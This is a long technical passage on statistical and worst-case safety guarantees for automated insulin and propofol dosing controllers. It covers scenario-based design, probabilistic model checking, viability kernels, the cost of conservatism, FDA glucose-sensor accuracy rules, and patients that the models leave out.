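A bound can still be calculated when some runs fail, but it is weaker. One failure in 300 runs raises the upper bound on the failure probability from 1.0% to about 1.6%. *SENTIL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) compared two of the several methods for calculating such bounds, using artificial data with a known true probability and 10,000 samples of 100 runs for each setting. Intervals from the Wilson method, an approximation, were meant to contain the true probability 95% of the time, but in some settings did so only 93.6% of the time. Intervals from the exact Clopper-Pearson method did so at least 95.6% of the time, which makes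 that method the better choice for a safety claim.

### Error that more simulation cannot remove

The confidence level accounts only for the randomness in sampling virtual patients from $F$. If $F$ does not match the real patient population, the bound holds for $F$ but may not hold for real patients. Sampling more virtual patients makes the bound more precise but does not correct the mismatch.

In the earlier single-dose example, 1.35 units took 5% of patients below 70 mg/dL if insulin sensitivity had a log-normal distribution with a log standard deviation of 0.4. Suppose researchers had estimated the 0.4 from 30 real patients. Even if they knew the median exactly, the 95% confidence interval for the log standard deviation would run from about 0.32 to 0.54. Over that interval, the share of patients below 70 mg/dL runs from about 2% to 11%. A simulation of a million virtual patients drawn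 with the value 0.4 would give 5.0%, with a margin of 0.04 percentage points. That margin covers only the sampling error in the simulation and omits the much larger uncertainty that comes from having only 30 real patients.

Testing on real patients removes the need for $F$. If 299 people drawn at random from the intended users all stay within the limits, the same formula gives an upper bound of 1% on the failure probability, without a physiological model. A trial of that size is feasible, but the 29,956 people needed for a bound of one in 10,000 rarely are, so claims about very rare harm usually rest on a fitted distribution. Another remedy is to require the bound to hold for every distribution in a set.

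### Designing a controller from the sample

In the methods so far, the controller is fixed before the sample is drawn. *Uncertain convex programs* (Calafiore and Campi, 2005) introduced the scenario approach, which instead uses the sample to choose the controller. The designer draws $N$ patients and picks the best-performing design that is safe for all of them.

With a single insulin dose, this means giving the largest dose that takes none of the $N$ patients below 70. The most sensitive patient in the sample determines that dose, so it takes a new patient below 70 only if that patient is more sensitive than all $N$. For a 5% failure probability at 95% confidence, the formula requires 59 patients. With the log-normal distribution above, the resulting dose would typically be about 1.05 units. A designer who knew the distribution exactly could give 1.35 units.

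A larger sample makes the dose more cautious because it is more likely to include a very sensitive patient. With 1,000 patients, the typical dose is about 0.72 units, close to the worst-case dose of 0.65. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) describes the sample size $N$ as the only tuning parameter. The designer can adjust $N$ to move between the two kinds of guarantee, although no finite sample provides a worst-case guarantee.

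Real controllers have more than one number to choose. Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved that if the designer chooses $d$ numbers, the probability of ending up with a design whose failure probability exceeds $\varepsilon$ is at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{d-1} \binom{N}{i}\, \varepsilon^i (1-\varepsilon)^{N-i} .$$

For $d=1$ this is $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, the same expression as for clean runs. The bound depends on $d$ because at most $d$ of the sampled patients determine the design. Removing any other patient would leave the design unchanged, so the design has in effect been tested on those other patients and passed. The sum is also the probability of seeing at most $d-1$ failures in $N$ tests when the failure probability is exactly $\varepsilon$. Tuning ten numbers until the sample is clean therefore supports the same bound as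 testing a finished controller and seeing nine failures. For a failure probability of 1% at 99.999% confidence, Campi and Garatti calculate that tuning ten numbers requires 2,942 samples, compared with 1,146 clean runs for a finished controller.

The theorem holds for any distribution, but it requires a convex problem, meaning that for every patient, any blend of two safe designs must also be safe. The gains of an insulin controller acting on nonlinear physiology generally don't satisfy this, because two gain settings can each be safe while a setting halfway between them is not. The approach is easier to use in predictive control, where the controller recalculates a plan of future inputs at every step. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) describes a version in which each sample is one possible course of the disturbances over the planning period. The bound then applies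 to a single plan rather than to a full day, in which a controller that replans every five minutes makes 288 plans.

If the problem is not convex, the designer can tune the controller in any way and then test it on a fresh sample. The simple formula applies again, but only to a single attempt. Suppose a team tests 20 different controllers on fresh samples of 299 patients and keeps one that passes. If all 20 had a failure probability just above 1%, there would still be a 64% chance that at least one passed. Dividing $\delta$ by 20 corrects for this and increases each sample to 597 patients. If the team instead reuses the original 299 patients for every attempt, there is no such simple correction, because the team has by then adapted the controller to those patients.

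### Enclosing the probability itself

If the model and the distribution of its parameters are known, the failure probability can be found without random sampling, as the total probability of all parameter values that lead to harm. *ProbReach* (Shmarov and Zuliani, 2014) presents a program that computes an interval certain to contain this total. The program divides the parameter ranges into boxes and uses a solver of the same kind as dReach to check whether each box leads to harm. Suppose that boxes holding 2% of the probability certainly lead to harm, boxes holding 95% certainly do not, and the remaining 3% is still undecided. The failure probability then lies between 2% and 5%, and dividing the undecided boxes further narrows the interval.

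Such an interval has no confidence level, because its computation doesn't depend on chance. When every uncertain parameter has a distribution, the interval can be made as narrow as the user likes. In one benchmark from *Probabilistic bounded reachability for hybrid systems with continuous nondeterministic and probabilistic parameters* (2014), ProbReach placed the probability between 0.5064 and 0.5072 after 1,869 seconds. But with the boxes, computing time again grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

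ProbReach therefore has a second mode, which draws parameter values at random and runs the rigorous solver on each one. *SReach* (Gao and Clarke, 2014) combines sampling and a rigorous solver in a similar way. An ordinary simulation might miss a brief dip in glucose because its time steps are too coarse, but the rigorous solver will not. The result is again a confidence interval, with sampling error but no numerical error.

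Shmarov, Paoletti and colleagues used both modes to design insulin controllers in *Automated Synthesis of Safe and Robust PID Controllers for Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2017). A PID controller calculates the dose from the current glucose error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change, each multiplied by a constant called a gain. The program searched for gains that minimise the probability of glucose leaving the range of 72 to 288 mg/dL during a day with three random meals. They set the upper limit well above the usual 180 because high glucose after meals is hard to avoid.

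The two guarantees gave very different results for their best controller. In the rigorous mode, ProbReach proved that glucose stays within the limits for 12 hours after any first meal of up to 88 g of carbohydrate. For the full day, the 99% confidence interval for the failure probability was 19.6% to 24.6%. The two results are compatible because the full day included a second meal that averaged 90 g. The failure probability counts a day as a failure however brief the violation, so it can be high even when glucose is rarely outside the limits. In 1,000 simulated days, this controller and three others never let glucose fall below 72, and glucose was above 288 for at most 0.45% of the time.

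In a later paper, Shmarov, Bartocci and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Synthesis of Safe Digital Controllers for Sampled-Data Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*, added a noisy sensor that takes a reading every five minutes. Glucose again had to stay between 72 and 288 mg/dL for 24 hours, and in the last half hour it also had to stay within 4.5 mg/dL of the target of 110. They wanted a probability of at least 0.95 that a day meets both conditions. The program produced three controllers of increasing complexity:

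| Controller | 99% confidence interval for the probability of a safe day |
|---|---|
| Present error only | 0.938 to 0.988 |
| Present and accumulated error | 0.939 to 0.989 |
| Present and accumulated error, and rate of change | 0.942 to 0.992 |

None of the controllers is shown to meet the 0.95 target, because every interval begins below it. The best controller may still be good enough, since most of its interval lies above the target. Shmarov and colleagues set the interval width to 0.05, so a controller could pass only if its interval reached 1. If the best controller's true probability is in the middle of its interval, at about 0.967, a rough calculation suggests that doubling the number of samples could have been enough to show that it meets the target.

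The probability of 0.942 to 0.992 describes different days in the life of one virtual patient, not a population of patients. The meal sizes, the time between meals and the sensor noise are random, but every physiological parameter has one fixed value, for a patient who weighs 100 kg. At 0.967, that patient would have about 12 failed days a year, although some of those days might only have ended slightly off target.

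### A thousand runs and "the entire parameter space"

Quansah and Bonnah vary the physiology. Their program SENTIL performs statistical model checking. It tests each simulated course against a precisely stated requirement and estimates the probability of meeting that requirement from the share of courses that meet it. Their insulin example uses the 2013 version of the UVA/Padova simulator. The requirements are a probability of at least 99.9% that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL for 24 hours, and a probability below 0.1% that it ever falls below 60 mg/dL.

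Quansah and Bonnah varied seven parameters: insulin sensitivity, carbohydrate absorption, the body's own glucose production, its use of glucose, stomach emptying, body weight and sensor noise. They chose 1,000 parameter combinations by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each parameter's range into 1,000 equal slices and draws one value from each. In the runs, patients whose insulin sensitivity was above 180 mg/dL per unit and who absorbed carbohydrate quickly had a 4.3% probability of glucose rising above 180 mg/dL after meals. Quansah and Bonnah then reduced the controller's gain from 0.05 to 0.038 units per mg/dL, and report this as "restoring safety across the entire parameter space".

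Taken literally, that is a worst-case guarantee, which a thousand runs cannot provide. Cutting each of the seven ranges into thirds gives 2,187 cells, so a thousand patients leave at least 1,187 of them empty. The problem Quansah and Bonnah found was itself confined to one corner of the space.

A more modest interpretation is that at least 99.9% of the parameter space is safe. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 2,995 clean independent runs. A thousand clean runs support 99.7% at that confidence, or 99.9% at only 63% confidence. Even these figures are too favorable, because Latin hypercube points are not independent of one another, and if the second round of runs used the same 1,000 points, the new gain had already been adapted to them.

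The result also does not show that 99.9% of patients are safe, because the points are spread evenly over plausible ranges rather than drawn from a fitted distribution. Campi and Garatti point out that the probability in such calculations is sometimes a real frequency and sometimes only a measure of how much weight each case gets, as it is here. A sensitivity above 180 corresponds to less than 9.4 units of insulin a day, using the rule that divides 1,700 by total daily insulin. The 100 simulated adults mentioned earlier all needed at least 21 units, although a small child may need under 10. The corner where the controller fails could therefore contain hardly any adults even if it fills much of the parameter space, and many young children even if it fills little.

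The remedy is also puzzling, because a lower gain means less insulin for the same high reading, which would normally make the peak after a meal higher. It could lower the peak if the old gain had made glucose swing up and down, but Quansah and Bonnah do not say that this happened. The search for weak spots is still useful, since it took only 4.3 minutes to find a type of patient whom the designer should worry about. These runs are better used to find such patients than to support the claim of safety that followed.

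SENTIL can also estimate the probability of much rarer events by copying the simulated runs that come closest to failure and continuing the simulation from those copies. In a collision-avoidance example, it took 8.3 seconds to estimate a probability of about one in ten million. Such precision would be hard to use for patients, because no group of measured patients is large enough to determine the tail of $F$ that accurately.

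### What a 1% failure probability can hide

Like the 5% risk of hypoglycaemia discussed earlier, a failure probability of 1% per day can describe very different situations:

| How the 1% arises | Patients with at least one failure in 100 days | Failures in 100 days for an affected patient |
|---|---|---|
| One patient in 100 fails every day | 1% | 100 |
| Every patient fails on 1% of days, at random | 63% | usually 1 to 3 |
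| 5% of patients fail on 20% of days, the rest never | 5% | about 20 |

A test that simulates one day for each patient cannot distinguish the three cases, because in each of them a run has a 1% chance of failing. The difference matters for treatment. If the controller fails every day for one patient in 100, a supervised first day would identify that patient before they take the device home. A supervised day would be of little use if the controller fails on 1% of days for every patient.

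To separate these cases, let $r(\theta)$ be the risk that a patient with parameters $\theta$ has a failure on a randomly chosen day. A bound on the average risk and a bound on the risk of individual patients are different statements:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim F}\,[\,r(\theta)\,] \le \varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr_{\theta \sim F}\,[\,r(\theta) \le \rho\,] \ge 1-\varepsilon .$$

The inequality on the right limits the share of patients whose own risk exceeds $\rho$. *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs* (2021) obtains guarantees of this type by sampling parameter values, computing the probability that each resulting model meets the requirement, and then bounding the share of models for which that probability is high enough.

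A designer might want to show that at most 1% of patients have a daily risk of failure above 1%. One way is to simulate 314 patients for 299 days each, or 93,886 days in total. If no failure occurs, this establishes the claim with 95% confidence. Another way is to simulate 29,956 patients for one day each. If more than 1% of patients had a daily risk above 1%, the average daily risk would be above one in 10,000, and 29,956 days without a failure rule that out at the same confidence. The second method needs less computation because simulating a new patient takes no extra work, but in a clinical trial, recruiting 314 people for ten months is far more realistic than recruiting 29,956 for a day.

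Small groups need their own samples. If children make up 5% of the population, 300 random patients will include about 15 of them. Fifteen runs without a failure support an upper bound of 18% on the failure probability for children, even though the full sample supports a bound of 1% for the population. Sampling groups separately requires knowing in advance which groups matter, and medical records don't label a group such as patients with sensitive tissues and fast digestion.

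### A population guarantee in law

US regulations already contain a requirement of this statistical kind. FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) wrote into the federal code the conditions under which a glucose sensor may pass its readings to other devices, including automated insulin pumps. The conditions date from 2018, when the agency classified the Dexcom G6 sensor. The manufacturer has to compare sensor readings with laboratory blood measurements in a clinical study that represents the intended users. For adults, the lower 95% confidence bound on the share of accurate readings must exceed these values:

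| Sensor reading | Within 15 mg/dL or 15% of blood glucose | Within 40 mg/dL or 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | 85% | 98% |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | 70% | 99% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | 80% | 99% |

The limits in mg/dL apply to readings below 70 mg/dL, and the percentage limits apply to the others. Because the requirement is set on the confidence bound rather than the observed share, smaller studies need a higher observed share to pass. If 90% of 300 low readings are within 15 mg/dL, the lower bound is about 87% and the sensor passes. With only 50 readings, the same 90% gives a lower bound of about 80%, and the sensor fails. Both calculations treat the readings as independent, but readings from the same person are not, and the regulation does not specify how to allow for this.

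The rule counts readings, not patients, so it bounds an average. Suppose a sensor gets 92% of low readings within 15 mg/dL for nine-tenths of its users and 50% for the remaining tenth. The overall share is about 88%, and the sensor would pass in a large enough study. Some provisions do protect particular groups. Manufacturers must show similar accuracy in children or justify the lack of such data, and the label must describe accuracy separately for each intended user population.

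Two conditions allow no exceptions. Blood glucose may never be above 180 when the sensor reads below 70, or below 70 when the sensor reads above 180. The second error is especially dangerous, because an automated pump would give insulin to someone who already has hypoglycaemia. These conditions are worded like worst-case guarantees, but the evidence for them comes from a finite study. Even 3,000 independent readings above 180 without such an error support only an upper bound of 0.1% on the error rate. At that rate, a person whose sensor takes a reading every five minutes and reads above 180 for a quarter of the day would have one such error about every two weeks.

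The legal minimum also allows less accurate sensors than those simulated above. If errors follow a bell curve, the errors of a sensor that just meets the 85% requirement have a standard deviation of about 10 mg/dL at low glucose. Shmarov and colleagues assumed 4.5 mg/dL in their 2019 paper, and Quansah and Bonnah assumed at most 2 mg/dL, so neither calculation covers a pump connected to the least accurate sensor the rule permits.

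## What does protecting the worst modelled patient cost the others?

A controller with a worst-case guarantee has to dose everyone as if they might be the most vulnerable patient in the modelled set. Control engineers use the term conservatism for the treatment withheld, or performance lost, because the controller guards against cases that don't apply to the patient being treated. In the single-dose example, the median patient's glucose was about 35 mg/dL higher under the worst-case guarantee than under the population guarantee.

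Conservatism has three sources, and each needs a different remedy. Some comes from including patients who are real but rare, and only data about the patient being treated can show that this patient is not one of them. Some comes from including patients who could not exist, because the designer varied each parameter independently. Accounting for correlations between parameters removes them. The remaining conservatism comes from loose calculations, and better algorithms can reduce it.

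### Impossible patients

The 2015 surgery benchmark by Chen, O'Kelly and colleagues lets body weight run from 0 to 300 kg. A narrower range would exclude impossible weights, but impossible combinations of plausible values are harder to spot. At the benchmark's nominal values, the liver releases about 3 mg of glucose per kg of body weight each minute and the body uses about as much, so glucose stays steady. The ranges also allow a patient whose liver releases none while the body uses about 7 mg/kg per minute. If the other parameters are nominal and insulin stays at its usual level, this patient's glucose falls from 100 to below 70 mg/dL in roughly half an hour. Nobody with these values would survive overnight, but a controller proved safe for the full ranges has to be safe for this patient too. Requiring production and use to balance at the patient's fasting glucose would remove such patients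 from the set.

Better data on each parameter does not remove unrealistic combinations of parameters. *Data-Driven Robust Control for Type 1 Diabetes Under Meal and Exercise Uncertainties* (2017) uses measurements to build a range for each uncertain quantity, with a method that remains valid when the quantities are correlated. To keep the total failure probability at $\varepsilon$ with $d$ quantities, each range has to reach the $1-\varepsilon/d$ quantile, which is about the 99.7th percentile for 18 quantities and a total of 5%. Together the ranges form a box, which still contains every combination of extreme values, including ones no patient has ever had.

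In *Robust PID control of propofol anaesthesia*, Gonzalez-Cava, Bagge Carlson and colleagues (2021) tuned one PID controller for 47 models of children's responses to propofol, and another for a larger set that covers those 47 and also contains responses that none of the children had. The two controllers react almost equally strongly to the present error, but the one for the larger set corrects a persistent error only about half as fast.

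### Slack from the calculation

Loose calculations can reduce treatment in two ways. If the designer computes dosing limits directly from an enclosure of the patient's possible states, a looser enclosure makes those limits stricter. Looseness can also make the safety proof fail for a finished controller that is safe, and the designer may then lower the doses until the proof succeeds.

One remedy is to split the uncertain set into smaller parts, as suggested for the surgical benchmark. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) notes that this can greatly reduce conservatism and proposes a way to choose where to split. But a tighter enclosure must still contain every course the system could take. In one example of the soundness bugs that Qian and Platzer found, Flow* reports a system as safe although one allowed course crosses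 the limit by less than a ten-millionth. An error that small would not matter for blood glucose, but nothing ensures that the bug's errors would always be so small.

How much the choice of method matters can be seen in a comparison by Hosseinzadeh, van Heusden and colleagues, in *Safety Enforcement in Closed-Loop Anesthesia*. They simulated the same 44 patients under the same limits on propofol and blood pressure, using three methods to enforce the limits. A reference governor moves the target depth of hypnosis gradually, so that the controller never asks for an unsafe dose. Safety-preserving control overrides the controller near the edge of the safe region. Predictive control plans doses ahead within the limits. All three kept every patient within the limits, but induction, the time it took to reach adequate depth, differed a great deal:

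| Method | Mean induction time | Longest induction time |
|---|---|---|
| Reference governor | 7.1 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Safety-preserving control | 5.3 minutes | 11.6 minutes |
| Predictive control | 4.3 minutes | 7.2 minutes |

Hosseinzadeh and colleagues call the slow inductions under the reference governor clinically unacceptable. The longest inductions under the other two could also delay securing the airway and starting surgery.

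Computational slack does not account for all of these differences. The reference governor's safety margins had to cover 1,000 virtual patients in each age group. The researchers drew every parameter for these patients at random from a range 10% wider than the largest deviation seen in real patients, so some of the delay probably comes from covering combinations of parameters that no real patient has. The predictive controller was faster, but it relies on a nominal model. The patients most likely to reach the limits are those who differ greatly from that model, and Hosseinzadeh and colleagues warn that the controller may not behave as designed for them.

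A better algorithm also cannot make up for the performance lost when different patients share one controller. Gonzalez-Cava and colleagues tuned a separate PID controller for each of their 47 models, and then a much more complex controller for each, which performed only slightly better. Giving each model its own PID controller, instead of using one controller for all 47, improved performance much more. All the designs gave clinically acceptable results in simulation, but the shared controllers responded more slowly to surgical stimulation.

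### Why one restrictive patient limits everyone

A blood pressure reading can be safe now and still be about to become unsafe, because propofol already in the blood has not yet taken full effect. A safety system therefore needs to know which states it can still rescue. The viability kernel is the set of states from which some permitted course of dosing keeps the patient within the safety limits until the end of the period considered. For patient $i$, with safe set $K$ and permitted infusion rates $U$, it is

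$$V_i(t) = \{\,x \in K : \text{some } u(\cdot) \in U \text{ keeps } x_i(s) \in K \text{ for all } s \in [t,\tau]\,\},$$

where $x_i(s)$ is the course that patient $i$ follows from state $x$ under the dosing plan $u$. If the kernel is empty, no dosing plan can keep the patient safe.

When the controller does not know which of $p$ patients it is treating, it needs a state from which one plan is safe for all of them. Such a state must lie in every patient's own kernel, so the kernel for the whole set can be no larger than the intersection:

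$$V_{\text{set}}(t) \subseteq V_1(t) \cap V_2(t) \cap \dots \cap V_p(t).$$

The reverse is less obvious, because a state in the intersection has a safe plan for each patient, but the plans might differ. If safety means keeping blood pressure above a limit, and more propofol always lowers the pressure, then stopping the pump is the safest plan for every patient. So if each patient has some safe plan, stopping the pump is safe for all of them, and the two sets are equal.

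*Model-Invariant Safety-Preserving Control*, published by Yousefi, van Heusden and colleagues in 2016, states the theorem more broadly. It requires only that the drug enters every patient's equations in the same direction, although its strength may differ. That condition is not enough when both high and low values can harm a patient. Suppose glucose changes at a rate of $2-v$ in one patient and $1-v$ in another, where $v$ is the insulin level, and the controller can change $v$ by at most 1 per unit of time. (The constants 2 and 1 can be treated as an extra state that never changes, so the example fits the theorem's form.) Both patients start with $v = 1.5$ and with glucose 0.125 from both its upper and lower limits. The first patient's glucose is rising and stays within the limits only if the controller raises insulin at full speed from the start, while the second patient's is falling and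 stays within them only if the controller lowers insulin at full speed from the start. The starting state is in both kernels, but no single plan is safe for both patients. The published proof fails because it takes a formula that holds only for each patient's own kernel and applies it to the intersection of the kernels.

The kernel for a set of patients can be smaller than the intersection of their individual kernels. This gap does not affect a one-sided limit on blood pressure, but it would matter for an insulin pump, where it could be large. Yousefi and colleagues also point out that their method covers only a finite list of models, because it cannot intersect infinitely many kernels one by one.

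The set of actions that are safe for every modelled patient can shrink but never grow as the designer adds patients. Suppose, ignoring delays, that each µg/ml of propofol in the blood lowers blood pressure by 8% of its starting value in patient A, 10% in patient B and 25% in patient C. If the fall must stay within 50%, the highest safe concentrations are 6.25, 5 and 2 µg/ml. A controller that cannot identify its patient must stop at 2. If A and B need 3 µg/ml for adequate anaesthesia and C needs only 2, a controller that could identify its patient could anaesthetise each of them safely. Under the shared limit, A and B remain too lightly anaesthetised because the limit must also be safe for C.

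### Nine simulated patients under three safety systems

In a 2018 study of propofol, Yousefi and colleagues measured this trade-off using the blood-pressure models of the 10 at-risk patients mentioned earlier. For nine of these patients, they also had a model of propofol's effect on depth of hypnosis, so they could simulate whether the patient was adequately anaesthetised.

The same PID controller dosed all nine simulated patients and aimed for a depth index of 50. A safety system left it alone while the patient's state was well inside the kernel and took over as the state approached the edge. It had to keep the fall in blood pressure under 50% and the propofol concentration in the plasma at or below 10 mg/l. Induction counted as complete once the depth index had been below 60 for more than 30 seconds. The three arms of the experiment differed in what the safety system knew about the patient:

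| What the safety system knew | Fall in pressure | Induction |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's own model | under 50% in all | complete in all |
| Only that the patient was somewhere in the set | under 50% in all | not complete in most |
| The same, but it discarded models that the readings contradicted | under 50% in all | complete in all |

In the second arm, the safety system could not observe the full state of an unknown patient, so it ran every blood pressure model alongside the patient and acted on the largest predicted fall. If the set included the patient's true model, the real fall stayed under 50% whenever the largest predicted fall did.

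The comparison between the first two arms comes close to isolating what other patients lose when the controller must also protect real but rare ones. Every model in the set describes an actual person, so the set contains no impossible combinations, and the researchers approximated the kernels in both arms. The main difference was that the safety system was no longer given the patient's identity. The set is small, with only ten patients. A larger one would cover more people but could only make the shared kernel smaller.

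The third arm used model falsification. At each reading, the software compared the measured pressure with each model's prediction. It discarded any model that was off by more than 17% and recalculated the kernel from the remaining models. The readings contain too little information to identify the patient's true model, but they can rule out models that are badly wrong. In two examples with real clinical data, the first few minutes were enough to discard the outliers. If readings are missing or uninformative, the software discards nothing and the original guarantee still holds.

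In the invented example with three patients, patient A's fall is 12% when the concentration reaches 1.5 µg/ml, whereas patient C's model predicts 37.5%. The difference exceeds 17 percentage points, so the software discards C's model. The highest permitted concentration then rises from 2 to 5 µg/ml, which is enough to anaesthetise A, even though the software cannot yet tell A from B.

The tolerance of 17% also limits how much falsification can help. A restrictive model stops the infusion when its predicted fall reaches 50%, and the software discards the model only if the measured fall is then less than 33%. A patient whose pressure has fallen by 40% at that point is still restricted by a model that does not describe them. With a limit of 30%, the measured fall would have to be less than 13% for the software to discard the model. Falsification therefore helps less when the pressure limit is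 stricter, which is also when the shared kernel is smallest.

The third arm's success also depends on favourable assumptions. The result comes from simulating patients with the same models that made up the set, so the set always contained each patient's true model. Yousefi and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be realistic and present the work as a proof of concept. They also assume that outlying readings have already been removed and that a population model predicts the concentration of propofol in each patient's plasma.

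The 17% tolerance also comes from these 10 patients. It is the largest error between measurement and prediction that Yousefi and colleagues found in them, so the rule never discards a true model in those patients. An eleventh patient drawn from the same population would have about a 1 in 11 chance of a larger error, even with a model fitted to that patient. If the software discards the true model of a sensitive patient, the remaining models may allow too much propofol, and the guarantee fails for a patient who needed it. A larger tolerance makes this less likely but leaves more of the restrictive models in place.

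Later work on adapting a model to the patient, such as *In-silico evaluation of three control methodologies with model adaptation* (2025), also relies on simulation. That paper also compares the algorithms' doses with clinical records and finds them close to what anaesthetists had given. This is encouraging evidence about ordinary dosing, but it does not establish that a limit holds for every patient in a set. Other ways of narrowing the set during treatment combine worst-case and population-level guarantees.

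### Is too little treatment a lesser harm?

In the second arm, every simulated patient counted as safe, including those whom the system never anaesthetised. The safe set limited the fall in pressure but required no minimum drug effect, so the guarantee did not protect patients from too little anaesthesia. A patient with a depth index above 60 may be aware during the operation, and surgery cannot properly begin until the index comes down.

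The usual reply is that the two harms differ in speed and reversibility. A controller that gives too little can give more at the next reading, but it cannot take back a dose. This argument works well when applied to a single dose of insulin, because low glucose does harm much faster than high glucose. The difference is even greater during surgery, because an anaesthetised patient cannot report symptoms. For that reason, MPOG (2026), an anaesthesia quality-improvement group, describes low glucose around the time of surgery as uncommon but potentially catastrophic.

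The argument weakens when the controller withholds treatment every day. A single high reading is reversible, but years of high readings cause irreversible damage. If a controller keeps most of its users 35 mg/dL higher than necessary to protect a few very sensitive ones, it replaces a rare, fast harm with a common, slow one. Which is worse depends on how many people are in each group and how severe each harm is, and a worst-case guarantee includes neither. Because low glucose causes harm faster, it is reasonable to give it more weight, but high glucose still has to be counted.

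In anaesthesia, both low blood pressure and awareness can do harm within minutes. *Intraoperative Hypotension Prediction* reviews a study of 33,000 patients in which even 1 to 5 minutes with a mean arterial pressure below 55 mmHg was linked to 18% higher odds of kidney injury and 30% higher odds of heart muscle injury. These are again only associations. Giving more propofol after a patient has been aware does not undo the awareness. The better argument for withholding propofol is that an anaesthetist is in the room, can see on the monitor that the patient is too lightly anaesthetised, and can decide what to do. Yousefi and colleagues intend the limits to work this way, as a signal that a patient is responding unusually.

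That works if the limit stops one patient in fifty. If it stops most patients, as in the second arm, the anaesthetist will have to override it routinely. A home user whose pump leaves glucose high all evening can also override it, by injecting insulin. The guarantee does not cover doses given by hand, so too much conservatism can undermine safety.

The 50% limit is a compromise. Patients in the nine trials that Alshammari and colleagues pooled had an average mean arterial pressure of about 91 mmHg before surgery. A 50% fall would leave them at about 45 mmHg, well below the minimum of 60 to 65 that guidelines generally recommend. A 30% fall would leave them at about 63, but with limits that strict, as noted earlier, some of the simulated patients could not be anaesthetised even with an exact model, so no method of reducing conservatism could have helped them. An anaesthetist would normally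 give fluids or a drug that raises blood pressure, but the simulated controller could only change the propofol dose.

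## What do the guarantees say about a patient the model leaves out?

Neither guarantee applies to a patient the model leaves out. A worst-case guarantee covers the modelled set, and a population guarantee covers patients drawn from the distribution $F$. A patient outside both may still be safe, but only through luck or through caution that the designer built in for other reasons. This problem did not arise in the propofol simulations because the set always contained the patient's own model, but nobody can be sure of that in a hospital or at home.

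### Three ways to be left out

In the simplest case, the equations describe the patient correctly, but the patient's parameters lie outside the stated range. In the second case, the patient's body does something the equations have no term for. During exercise, for example, muscles take up glucose without needing much insulin, and during an infection, stress hormones raise glucose. The 2008 simulator had this kind of gap because it left out glucagon. In the third case, the equipment is at fault because the sensor misreads or the pump delivers less than the controller specified.

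FDA's non-binding guidance *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) recommends that manufacturers consider a similar list. It includes patient factors such as disease progression, daily rhythms, other treatments and changes of position, and device problems such as noisy or inaccurate sensors, lost communication, delays and pumps that deliver the wrong amount. It also includes user errors, which few proofs cover.

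Widening the interval helps with the first kind of patient. In the earlier single-dose example, the worst-case dose of 0.65 units was safe for sensitivities up to 200 mg/dL per unit. At that dose, a patient with a sensitivity of 250 would end at about 38 mg/dL. Extending the interval to 250 lowers the dose to 0.52 units, which is safe for this patient. For a population guarantee, measuring more real patients plays the same role, because it helps $F$ give such people their proper weight.

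Suppose sensitivity follows the distribution in the example, but either exercise removes another 40 mg/dL after the dose or the sensor reads 200 when the patient's glucose is really 150. The US sensor rule allows sensor errors of that size in some readings.

| What happens | Share below 70 mg/dL after 0.65 units | Share below 70 mg/dL after 1.35 units |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing unexpected | 0.03% | 5% |
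| Exercise removes another 40 mg/dL | 0.5% | 24% |
| Sensor reads 200 instead of 150 | 1.2% | 34% |

Simulating a million more virtual patients would still give 5% for the larger dose, because the simulation leaves out exercise and sensor error. The smaller dose protects patients much better against both, but this is a by-product of guarding against very sensitive patients, and the proof doesn't establish how much exercise or sensor error the dose can tolerate.

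A designer could account for exercise by treating sensitivity as if it could reach 289, which lowers the dose to 0.45 units. But choosing that number requires knowing how exercise affects glucose, and a designer who knows that can add the effect to the equations. Sometimes no interval for sensitivity is wide enough to account for exercise. For example, a patient who starts exercising at 100 mg/dL and receives no insulin ends at 60 mg/dL whatever their sensitivity, because the model multiplies sensitivity by the dose, which is zero.

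### A theorem tried on a more complicated body

Singh and colleagues proved that their controller keeps glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL in a three-state patient model. In simulations of that model, glucose stayed within these limits even when they tripled the patient's insulin sensitivity without giving the controller the new value. They then tested the same controller outside that model, without retuning it, on six virtual patients from a 13-state simulator based on the UVA/Padova equations. The meals contained 40, 60 and 40 g of carbohydrate, less in total than on any day of the main three-day test on the three-state model.

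| Virtual patient | Time above 180 mg/dL, no meals | Time above 180 mg/dL, three meals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 7.9% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 8.1% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 10.4% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 9.2% |
| 5 | 0% | 2.7% |
| 6 | 0% | 1.3% |

With meals, control was good. Mean time in range was 93.4%, compared with the usual clinical target of at least 70%, and glucose never fell below 70 mg/dL or rose above 250 mg/dL. But all six patients spent time above the limit, from about 18 minutes to two and a half hours in a day. The theorem covers only the three-state model, so this doesn't contradict it. Singh and colleagues describe extending it to the 13-state model as an open problem.

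Singh and colleagues attribute the high readings to the mismatch between the models and to the controller's having no warning of meals. The lack of warning cannot be the main reason, because the theorem already allows for unannounced meals, and three of the six patients exceeded 180 without eating. Delay is a more likely cause. In the three-state model, insulin from the pump enters the blood at once, whereas in the simulator it first has to be absorbed from under the skin. Singh and colleagues leave this delay and the sensor's delay to future work. A designer could imitate part of the delay by letting insulin act more slowly in the three-state model, with a lower minimum for $P_2$. That would make the inequalities behind the theorem even harder to satisfy together, which already looked difficult.

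None of the six patients had low glucose, which is reassuring but weak evidence. Even if they were a random sample, the upper bound on the share of patients whose glucose would fall below 70 would still be as high as 39%.

Neither test included exercise, and the proof for the lower limit excludes it by assuming that the disturbance $D$ only adds glucose. With the paper's nominal values, if a patient is at 70 mg/dL and insulin has no effect, glucose rises at 0.28 mg/dL per minute, or about 17 mg/dL per hour. Exercise that removes glucose faster than that, as a bike ride easily can, would push the patient below the limit. Allowing $D$ to be negative would include exercise in the modelled set, but the inequality for the lower limit would then fail.

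### Three standard deviations inside a worst-case proof

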